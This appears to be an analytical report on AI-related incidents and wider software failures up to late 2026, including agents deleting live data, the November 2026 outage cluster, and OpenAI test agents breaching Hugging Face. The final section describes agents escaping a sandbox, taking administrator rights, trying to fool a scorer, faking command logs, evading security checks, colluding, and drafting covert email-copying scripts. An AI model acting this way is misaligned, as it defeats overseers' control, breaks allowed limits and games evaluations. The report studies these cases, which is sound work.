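Rental firms could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect their cars, and staff had to reconstruct records by hand. This account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. He has a point, but the backups were set up so that one mistake could destroy them along with the original data, and a careless employee with the same token could have made that mistake.

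*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. In September, an agent clearing out a test folder followed 614 links in it to a developer's working files. It deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The only source for the September case is a Reddit post that its author later removed, as TechRadar's *'I broke something'* acknowledges.

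In the most disputed case, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had failed for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage mainly affected China. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools.

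Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved, but calls its involvement a coincidence. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a cause. Amazon is right that any tool or person could have misused the same permissions, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests it thought a human check was missing. The harm was small on either account.

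### Cars that crash and fleets that stop

The clearest evidence of deaths comes from driver-assistance systems. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse, meaning inattention by drivers, apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much control it took over. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings, but it did not accept the regulator's analysis and maintains that drivers must stay attentive and ready to take over.

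These crashes were separate events that together killed far fewer than 100 people. A threshold for single failures will always exclude harm that accumulates this way, even if the total becomes large.

Robotaxis bring a different risk, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. This is the kind of interaction Perrow described, in which a safeguard that works for one car fails when hundreds need it at the same time.

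Regulators can also take a fleet of AI-driven cars out of service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise soon halted its driverless service across the country. The suspension did little harm to the public because passengers had other ways to travel.

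### Hospitals and public agencies

Medical failures are harder to count because the patients were already ill. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested software from the health records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the hospital studied, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning hospitals do before using the model. The study does not show that anyone died because of a missed alert, and doctors can recognise sepsis without the software.

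Reuters reported in February 2026 on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The US medical regulator had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and wider use of the device could explain part of the rise.

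Deaths linked to chatbots raise the same problem of causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death.

The most expensive public-sector case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to decide which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials then demanded full repayment from many families over minor errors. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, the government resigned in January 2021, and compensation has cost billions of euros.

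The damage was large enough to make this a major failure involving AI, but it isn't clear that AI caused it. The model only selected cases, people decided to demand all the money back, and the harshness came largely from the rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without any machine learning. It averaged people's annual income across the year to calculate what they owed, and unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

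### When an AI service goes down

Outages of AI services usually have ordinary technical causes. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services failed for more than four hours. OpenAI said a new monitoring program had overloaded the system that manages its servers, and the overload prevented engineers from removing the program. In June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network and disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. The models worked correctly in both cases.

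Anthropic's chatbot and coding tool had more errors than usual during two periods on 13 November 2026. Lorin Hochstein (2026), who listed that week's outages in *Incidents in the news*, found no published explanation for either period.

A supplier may also withdraw a model deliberately. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that Windsurf, a coding tool company, had relied on. Reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic executive said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere, but not enough to serve all its users as before.

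So far, these interruptions have usually just wasted working time. That is reassuring only about how people use AI now. A programmer who loses an assistant for four hours can write code by hand or wait until the afternoon, but a hospital that had replaced its triage nurses with AI would have no nurses to take over and patients who could not wait.

### What the incident databases count

Two public databases try to track such events. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review them and group those about the same event. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses this database, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The OECD's monitor finds news articles automatically and records far more, a few hundred incidents and hazards a month. Both databases include deepfakes, scams and other misuse, so neither total counts only accidents.

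The monitor's entry on Kiro shows how a press report becomes a data point. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) has an AI-generated summary, which the OECD warns is not its official view. The summary refers to at least two outages, including the one Amazon says never happened. It mentions that Amazon blamed user error but describes the tool's actions as central. The Financial Times may be right, but the entry adds no independent evidence, and anyone who counts entries will count the event as established.

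These totals therefore measure attention as well as harm. A developer's lost files attracted more than 1,400 comments on Reddit within five days, while a hospital model's failure to detect sepsis may go unnoticed until researchers test the model. Each may be recorded as a single entry. More journalists now cover AI, and more companies use it, so the number of incidents could rise even if each system became safer. Measuring safety would require dividing the number of failures by the number of tasks or hours of use, but almost no company publishes those figures.

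People may also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* notes that many people blamed AI for the November 2026 outages before anyone had established what caused them. Cato opposes heavy regulation of AI and has an interest in making this point, but the point is fair. Companies, meanwhile, have reasons to keep quiet about AI failures. The public learned about Kiro because four people talked to a newspaper. The counts therefore probably overstate AI's role in famous outages and miss many small failures inside firms.

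### How often has software failed on this scale without AI?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made one of the first careful attempts to count deaths from computer failures. In *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), he estimated that about 1,100 people, give or take 1,000, had died in such accidents by the end of 1992. Problems in how people and computers worked together accounted for more than 90 per cent of the deaths, including those aboard the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Physical faults, such as electromagnetic interference, accounted for about 4 per cent.

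Software errors caused only about 3 per cent of the deaths, or 30. A timing fault in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers, and a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 killed two patients. Counting only faulty code thus reduces the total from about 1,100 deaths to 30. Counts of AI accidents will vary just as widely depending on what they include, since many of these accidents also involve a person who trusted a system too much or gave it too much access.

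In 2003 a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile and that its operators, who had little time to decide, accepted the classification. The system was automated but did not use modern AI.

Several later failures meet the threshold for a major technological failure:

| Event | What the software did | Harm |
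|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | A bug stopped a utility's alarms, so its operators did not notice that power lines were failing | About 50 million people lost power; US costs of $4 billion to $10 billion |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor | 189 and 157 deaths |
| US halt to flight departures, January 2023 | A database of safety notices for pilots failed after contractors accidentally deleted files | Domestic departures stopped for about 90 minutes |
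| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers | About 8.5 million computers affected; an estimated $5.4 billion in losses for large US companies |

The two 737 MAX crashes are the clearest example of software killing people on this scale. Boeing added the software to make the plane handle like older models. It behaved as designed, but it was designed to rely on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first plane did not know it existed.

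The CrowdStrike failure shows how fast a fault can spread when airlines, banks and hospitals all use the same security product. A configuration update called for 21 pieces of data, but the company's software supplied only 20 and crashed when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

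The table lists five major failures in about 21 years, four of them between October 2018 and July 2024. It is certainly incomplete, and software was only one of the causes in each case, so the rate depends on how strictly one counts. A reasonable estimate is that conventional software now contributes to a major technological failure somewhere in the world at least every year or two. The US ground stop of November 2026, which officials do not attribute to AI, may be another such failure. *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (Protos, 2026) reports that the transport secretary put its cost in the billions.

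This rate is a better starting point for a forecast than the short record of AI accidents. Companies are adding AI to the same kinds of systems, so a major failure involving AI within ten years would not require a new type of accident. That failure alone would not show that AI had made such failures more common.

### Hochstein's prediction

In the January 2023 failure, the contractors deleted the files while trying to fix a mismatch between the main database and its backup. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability on the blog Surfing Complexity, expects AI agents to similarly make an incident worse by trying to fix it.

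He made the prediction on 22 August 2026, in response to Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents respond first when a service breaks and call an engineer only when they cannot fix the problem. Tane has founded a company based on the idea. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) describes how this could go wrong. Companies will have to let the agents change live systems without asking. The agents will fix many problems, but one day they will meet one they cannot solve, and instead of calling for help they will try to fix it and make it worse. Engineers will arrive late, face both the original fault and the effects of the attempted repairs, and perhaps have to fight agents that are still making changes.

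Hochstein argues that a controller must be complex to handle many different situations, but that the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to understand what it is doing when it fails. He adds that agents pursue their goals in ways a human colleague would not, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. He expects better models to be harder to predict, but this is debatable, since developers might train models to ask for help more reliably.

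No public report yet describes the whole sequence. Hochstein listed nine outages in November 2026, and none has a published cause of this kind, although several have no detailed explanation. Parts of the sequence have happened. The PocketOS agent turned a minor credentials problem into a lost database, but it was not responding to an outage. Futurism reports network engineer Sayali Patil's account of agents that were meant to fix slow connections but shut down a server that three other important services were using. That case is closer to the whole sequence, but it was small and came before the prediction.

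Conventional automation has come closer still to a major technological failure. On 23 July 2026 Microsoft began repairing one optical device in its Azure cloud network, but a software defect expanded the job to every such device connecting a data centre to the outside. A safety check approved the work because it tested the effect of losing each device separately, not all of them together. According to Surfing Complexity, the automatic recovery system then failed because it needed the connection that the repair had cut. The disruption lasted about five hours.

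On 19 October 2026, a cable fault cut one of two power feeds at a Google data centre while engineers had the other disconnected for maintenance. Two controllers should have started the diesel generators, but both used the same logic, which treated voltage on the disconnected feed as incoming power. According to Surfing Complexity, the engineers tried to switch to the generators remotely, but a controller blocked them. They restored power from a standby supplier 54 minutes after the outage began. An AI agent might have noticed that the feed was disconnected, but it might also have tried several other actions before anyone could stop it.

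The conditions for Hochstein's scenario are spreading. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, a company announcement from 19 November 2026, advertises agents that take the first alert, resolve what they can and call engineers only when necessary. The company reports that training raised the model's success rate in a single investigation from 6.9 to 38.8 per cent on a set of incidents. Running five investigations together improves the results, but a system that often misidentifies the cause of a hard problem needs a way to determine when it should stop. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds that language models search logs extremely well but still struggle to tell a cause from a coincidence.

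Hochstein gave neither a date nor a minimum size for the incident he expects, so its absence after three months is only weak evidence against his prediction. Confirming the prediction would require a company to publish a record of what its agents changed and when its engineers took over. Many outage reports are only a few paragraphs long and omit how people responded, so the first such incident could happen without outsiders recognising it.

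## What part did AI play in the outages of November 2026?

Between 12 and 22 November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft's email, American air traffic, several banks, two airlines and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Many people suspected a cyberattack or an AI system out of control. Public evidence links AI only to the NSA outage, and only indirectly. AI tools had helped find the software flaws the agency was fixing when its network failed.

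### What failed, and what the operators said

Most of the causes below come from Hochstein's list. The New Indian Express' *Who's minding the tolling bells?* adds the failure at Delta.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email | A dormant defect in the servers that route traffic |
| 13 November | Flight departures across the United States | A new router that flooded the air traffic network with data |
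| 13–14 November | Workday, which many companies use for payroll | Services at the backup site wrote to the live databases |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug in the bank's internal hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines' applications for pilots | None given |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |
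| 17 November | Apple services, including iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins on Marriott's website and app | An unspecified technical issue |
| 22 November | Delta Air Lines, with more than 2,000 flights delayed | None given |

KSL dates the Microsoft outage to 11 November, but Microsoft recorded it as lasting from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The earlier date may refer to a step that preceded the outage. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that an automatic system moved traffic from the meeting service Teams to the servers that also handled email at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, which was still the evening of the 11th in the United States.

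Those servers contained a defect that Microsoft had introduced in July, and nearly 14 per cent of them were out of use for an unrelated reason. When American traffic peaked, the extra load triggered the defect and servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which froze as well. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent had stopped responding, and a separate fault disabled the barriers that should have contained the problem. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic made them freeze again.

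This accident fits Perrow's theory closely. Two safeguards, moving Teams to other servers and redirecting traffic away from failed ones, helped the failure spread. Microsoft now plans to loosen the coupling by dividing its capacity into smaller, separate zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing an old copper line with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. When the new router there came on, it and another router in Amarillo, Texas, made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment became unstable, and the problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route.

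Counts of cancelled flights differ mainly because they cover different periods. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the FAA's figure of about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and notes that the ground stop did not cause them all. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports more than 5,000 further cancellations on the Saturday, so totals of around 18,000 probably cover both days. Antipov's figure of more than 20,000 covers a week.

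The companies and the FAA still disagree about what went wrong with the routers. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* quotes Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the routers' manufacturer, as saying that "the device functioned as it was configured to by the installer". The latest official account is the one FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave at a congressional hearing on 1 December, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Bedford said that an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the network over a backup copper line.

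L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the switch to fibre made worse. Bedford's account is more detailed, but it rests on a preliminary analysis that the FAA is still evaluating. A faulty line and incompatible routers could both have contributed.

CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost of the Microsoft outage at about $7 billion and that of the ground stop at $1.9 billion. The first estimate is about $17 for each of the roughly 420 million people affected, which is plausible for a day without email, though people can often catch up on the work later. Both estimates exceed $1 billion, so both events count as major technological failures.

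### How finding flaws faster could cause outages

Several officials and security experts connect the outages to AI without claiming that any AI system malfunctioned. They begin with how quickly AI now finds security flaws. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 in a monthly update a year earlier. That month, AI also helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. In November, the security company Calif used AI to help find one in Java, another widely used language.

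Once the supplier publishes a patch, organisations that use the software have to install it quickly, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes and then attack anyone who has not installed it. AI speeds up this work too. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt says in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* that only months ago teams would have tested updates for longer and introduced them gradually.

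The teams that install patches have not sped up to match, as Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, points out in WKNO's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026). Staff therefore install more changes at once, with less testing, often on old systems that may react unexpectedly, and some of those systems fail.

More fixes could mean more outages even if nobody cut any testing. If each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a large organisation, the chance of at least one breakage in a month would be about 1.7 per cent with 170 fixes and about 13 per cent with 1,400. If hurried testing also doubled the risk of each fix, the chance with 1,400 fixes would rise to 24 per cent. These risks are invented, and no organisation uses every product that Microsoft patches.

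Moneywise had warned months before the outages that bank customers might temporarily lose service while banks secured their systems against flaws found by AI, so the explanation was not invented afterwards. In the week of the outages, The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and NSA officials had told Congress that patches for such flaws had caused them. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a congressional official's comment that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". The briefings were closed, however, and the newspaper relied on three unnamed sources, according to Antipov.

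### Does the explanation fit each outage?

This explanation fits the NSA outage best. The agency mentioned only maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. Hochstein notes that this was the only outage on his list that reporters explicitly linked to work on security flaws.

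Even in this case, nobody has shown that the NSA rushed. CISA had issued its PHP alert on 21 October, nearly four weeks before the network failed. The network is also cut off from the public internet, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* notes, so the NSA probably had more time to test patches than a bank would. A patch for flaws that AI had helped find apparently caused the outage, but the NSA may have tested that patch carefully.

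JPMorgan may be a second case. The Cato Institute attributes the banks' problems to patches for flaws found by AI, and the reported briefings to Congress support that explanation. But JPMorgan has said only that a software bug affected its hardware systems. That bug may or may not have come from a security patch.

The Microsoft outage does not fit the pattern of a rushed fix. The defect came from a July fix that engineers deployed gradually over several weeks and that then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft's Charles Lamanna explains that load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker hardware. Better tests might have caught it, but the problem was how Microsoft tested rather than a shortage of time. Microsoft has not disclosed what the fix was for, so it could have been a response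 to a security flaw, but engineers still deployed it slowly.

The ground stop doesn't fit either. L3Harris was replacing the copper line because it was due to be discontinued, not because anyone had found a flaw in software. Some people suspected a more direct role for AI because the FAA had reportedly installed SMART, an AI tool for managing air traffic, a few days earlier. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART played no role and had no connection to the core radar and tracking systems. His denial is weak evidence by itself, but blocking the two router sites stabilised the network, which would be surprising if SMART had caused the flood.

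Workday's failure involved its backup site, and The New Indian Express attributes it to a backup test that went wrong. Apple's internal update may have included security fixes, but Apple has not said so. United, Marriott and Delta have given too little information to test the explanation.

Krebs thought that AI-assisted discovery and patching was probably a common factor, though he saw no evidence of a shared patch. He spoke before Microsoft published its final report and Bedford testified, and both accounts are evidence against his view. Clayton gave a broader explanation, that the outages resulted from institutions patching and upgrading old systems. The ground stop did follow an upgrade, but the contractor was replacing copper wire, which was not a response to AI. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the data scientist Vasant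 Dhar complains that "no one has fully explained anything".

### Was the week unusual?

Rob Karas, an official at CISA, had his team compare the outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He found they were "up a little bit", but not enough to make a big difference (MeriTalk, 2026).

Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about services, shows a much larger increase. Americans submitted nearly 6 million reports in the seven days to 16 November, more than in any other week of the past year. The number of services with problems was also high, although a few other weeks had more.

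The two sources measure different things, since one large outage can produce millions of complaints. Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* counts 3.9 million American reports about Microsoft services in the 60 hours after that outage began. That is about two-thirds of the reports in the record week. People also complained about services that were working. Reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times the normal level, probably because emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed Gmail.

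People worldwide submitted more than 7.7 million reports about Microsoft. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) lists more than 17 million reports for the October 2025 failure of Amazon's cloud business, so the Microsoft outage was not even the largest of the past 14 months. It was unusually long, though, with reports staying at a fifth or more of their peak for about 20 hours, roughly twice as long as in any other large outage of the past year.

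Rohit Krishnan of the Wharton School makes the strongest claim that the cluster was abnormal. He found that it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. TechRadar, which reports the finding, does not explain how he chose the outages or ranked their severity. Either choice could change the result a great deal. Counting the famous organisations that failed would put this week near the top, while counting affected users would give Microsoft most of the weight.

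The run of failures could also be a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures together were "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared cause. Whether they were improbable depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently, about once a week on average, the chance of six or more in a given week is about one in 1,700, but the chance of at least one such week in 13 years is about one in three. If the average is one every two weeks, the chance of at least one such week in 13 years falls to about 1 per cent.

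Nobody has published a good figure for the normal rate of major outages. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. Adding banks, airlines and government networks would bring the rate closer to one a week. The tracker lists 44 outages for the previous six years, about seven a year. Cloud failures may have become more common well before the November cluster, although the tracker may have missed more of the older ones.

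News coverage also makes outages look more clustered than they are. After Microsoft's email and the country's flights had stopped, a sign-in problem at a hotel chain became national news. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) suggests that the outages may not have happened "at once".

Even if November 2026 had unusually many outages, AI may not have caused them. The Rands in Repose blog post *Is Everything Broken?* explains that companies make many complicated changes in the weeks before Black Friday to prepare for holiday traffic. More changes mean more failures, even if AI plays no part in finding security flaws. The post also suggests that companies expecting AI to raise productivity may have laid off people who knew how their systems worked and had never written it down. Those layoffs would be a plausible indirect role for AI, but the post does not link them to any of the November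 outages.

### Who blames AI, and for what?

*Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) makes the boldest claim about AI's role, saying the outages were most likely "the first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI. Its list of causes does not support such a broad description. The list begins with the replacement of copper wire at the FAA and includes cyberattacks, which are a form of misuse and which the operators say did not cause these outages.

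Senator Mark Warner also blamed rushed patching, and said there was good reason to believe the disruptions were "unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer". He could be right about the NSA and the banks, but he was describing the outages in general when most of their causes were still unclear.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026), cybersecurity specialist Adam Segal concludes that the public evidence shows unconnected events with different technical causes. He finds the suspicion that an AI tool broke the air traffic system less plausible than the idea that AI puts pressure on companies to patch, which he sums up as "move fast and fix things, but still break them inadvertently".

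People who accept the patching explanation still disagree about whether AI did harm overall. The Cato Institute argues that AI may have prevented something worse, because attackers could have done far more damage than a few hours of downtime if they had found the PHP flaws first. The flaws were so serious that many websites, including government ones, went offline for repairs rather than risk an attack. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026) blames the AI industry, because its models can find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can fix them, and calls for a freeze on frontier development.

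Cato compares the present with a world in which attackers have powerful AI and defenders don't. In that world, the patches are clearly worth the occasional outage. Obsolete compares the present with a world in which companies had stopped building such models. Some of the flaws might then have stayed hidden, since VandeHei and Allen describe weaknesses buried in decades-old systems. To choose between these views, we would need to know roughly how many flaws attackers would have found without AI, and neither side offers an estimate.

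Cato's comparison is the better guide for an organisation deciding whether to install a patch today, because attackers already have the tools. It is less useful for judging whether companies should have built those tools. The November outages provide little evidence on either question, since only one has a confirmed link to patching.

### Which of the five routes does the evidence support?

The evidence supports only one way that AI contributed to the outages, which is by speeding up work in which people then made mistakes. It supports this with any confidence only for the NSA, where AI increased the number of flaws that needed fixing and a change made by people then disrupted the network. The same may have happened at JPMorgan. Neither outage would be an AI-caused failure under the strict definition, though both could be under the OECD's broad one.

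There is no good evidence that an AI component erred or that an agent took a damaging action. SMART is the only component that has been seriously suspected, and the findings about the routers make it an unlikely cause. Microsoft specifically denied that "AI / agents" caused its outage. Most of the other operators have said less about AI, so the main evidence that no agent caused their outages is that none has been reported.

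No failure of an AI service caused these outages either. In Microsoft's case, some features of its assistant Copilot and tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 stopped working because they needed the email system. Hospitals in Britain rescheduled procedures and Immigration New Zealand paused visa processing because both depended on Microsoft's ordinary software. A hospital that also relied on Copilot to sort its correspondence would have lost that help at the same time as the ordinary software.

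AI-written code is harder to rule out as a cause. Microsoft's final report excluded the use of AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista, but JPMorgan has not said who or what wrote its bug, and Apple has not described its faulty update. AI may well have written some of the code involved, though not necessarily the faulty part. JPMorgan could settle the question for its outage by publishing where the bug came from and how it passed testing.

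## Were the unauthorized actions of AI agents in 2026 accidents or early loss of control?

No good evidence links an AI agent to the November outages. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was an accident because nobody intended the harm. It was also a limited loss of control, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for weeks and the company's first attempt to fix the problem failed.

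### What the agents did

In a technical report on the breach, OpenAI says it was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

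Many of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to succeed. They found that they could leave each other messages, and eventually reach the internet, through the server that supplied their software packages.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
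|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the package server | Traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline and closed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7–8 July | Got online again through a different weakness | Restarted the tests |
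| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of a computing cluster at OpenAI | Received an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected credentials for other internal systems and copied some private data to public pages. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data or the availability of its products. The reported harm is far below the threshold for a major technological failure.

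Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection. If so, a safety measure caused the problem, as Perrow's theory would predict.

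### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the models wrote before acting. This reasoning may not fully explain why the models acted as they did, but it is the best evidence available.

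Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents quickly worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

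OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. An automated analysis judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of them. The motive still matters for classifying the breach, because an agent that studies the scorer is learning how to defeat the people who set the test, which goes beyond cheating by stealing answers.

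Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. One concluded "Sacrifice rational" even though it had a lot of computing time left. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

Many of the agents also recognised that they were not supposed to attack Hugging Face. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found agents noting that the attack was outside the task and sometimes asking whether it was ethical. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which had said a month before the investigators published that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent refused to join the attack, but far more often the agents carried on, including one that explained its decision with "task impossible, peers doing it". Only a handful considered alerting a human,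 and none tried.

The agents often tried to get past automated security checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent faked the record of a command, and every known case was a small test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if the investigators received different logs.

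The focus on automated checks is only partly reassuring, because companies will increasingly leave oversight to software as nobody can read thousands of transcripts that each run to millions of words. But the agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, and OpenAI now plans to monitor it more closely. Such monitoring would probably have exposed this attack within hours.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The main account is well supported because the investigators also traced messages to the agents that sent them, but the percentages are rough.

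### The case for calling it an accident

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. The programmer Simon Willison called the incident an "accidental attack". On this reading, the agents did what software does when people set it a badly designed task. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible problems, connected them through a shared server and switched off safeguards that its commercial products have.

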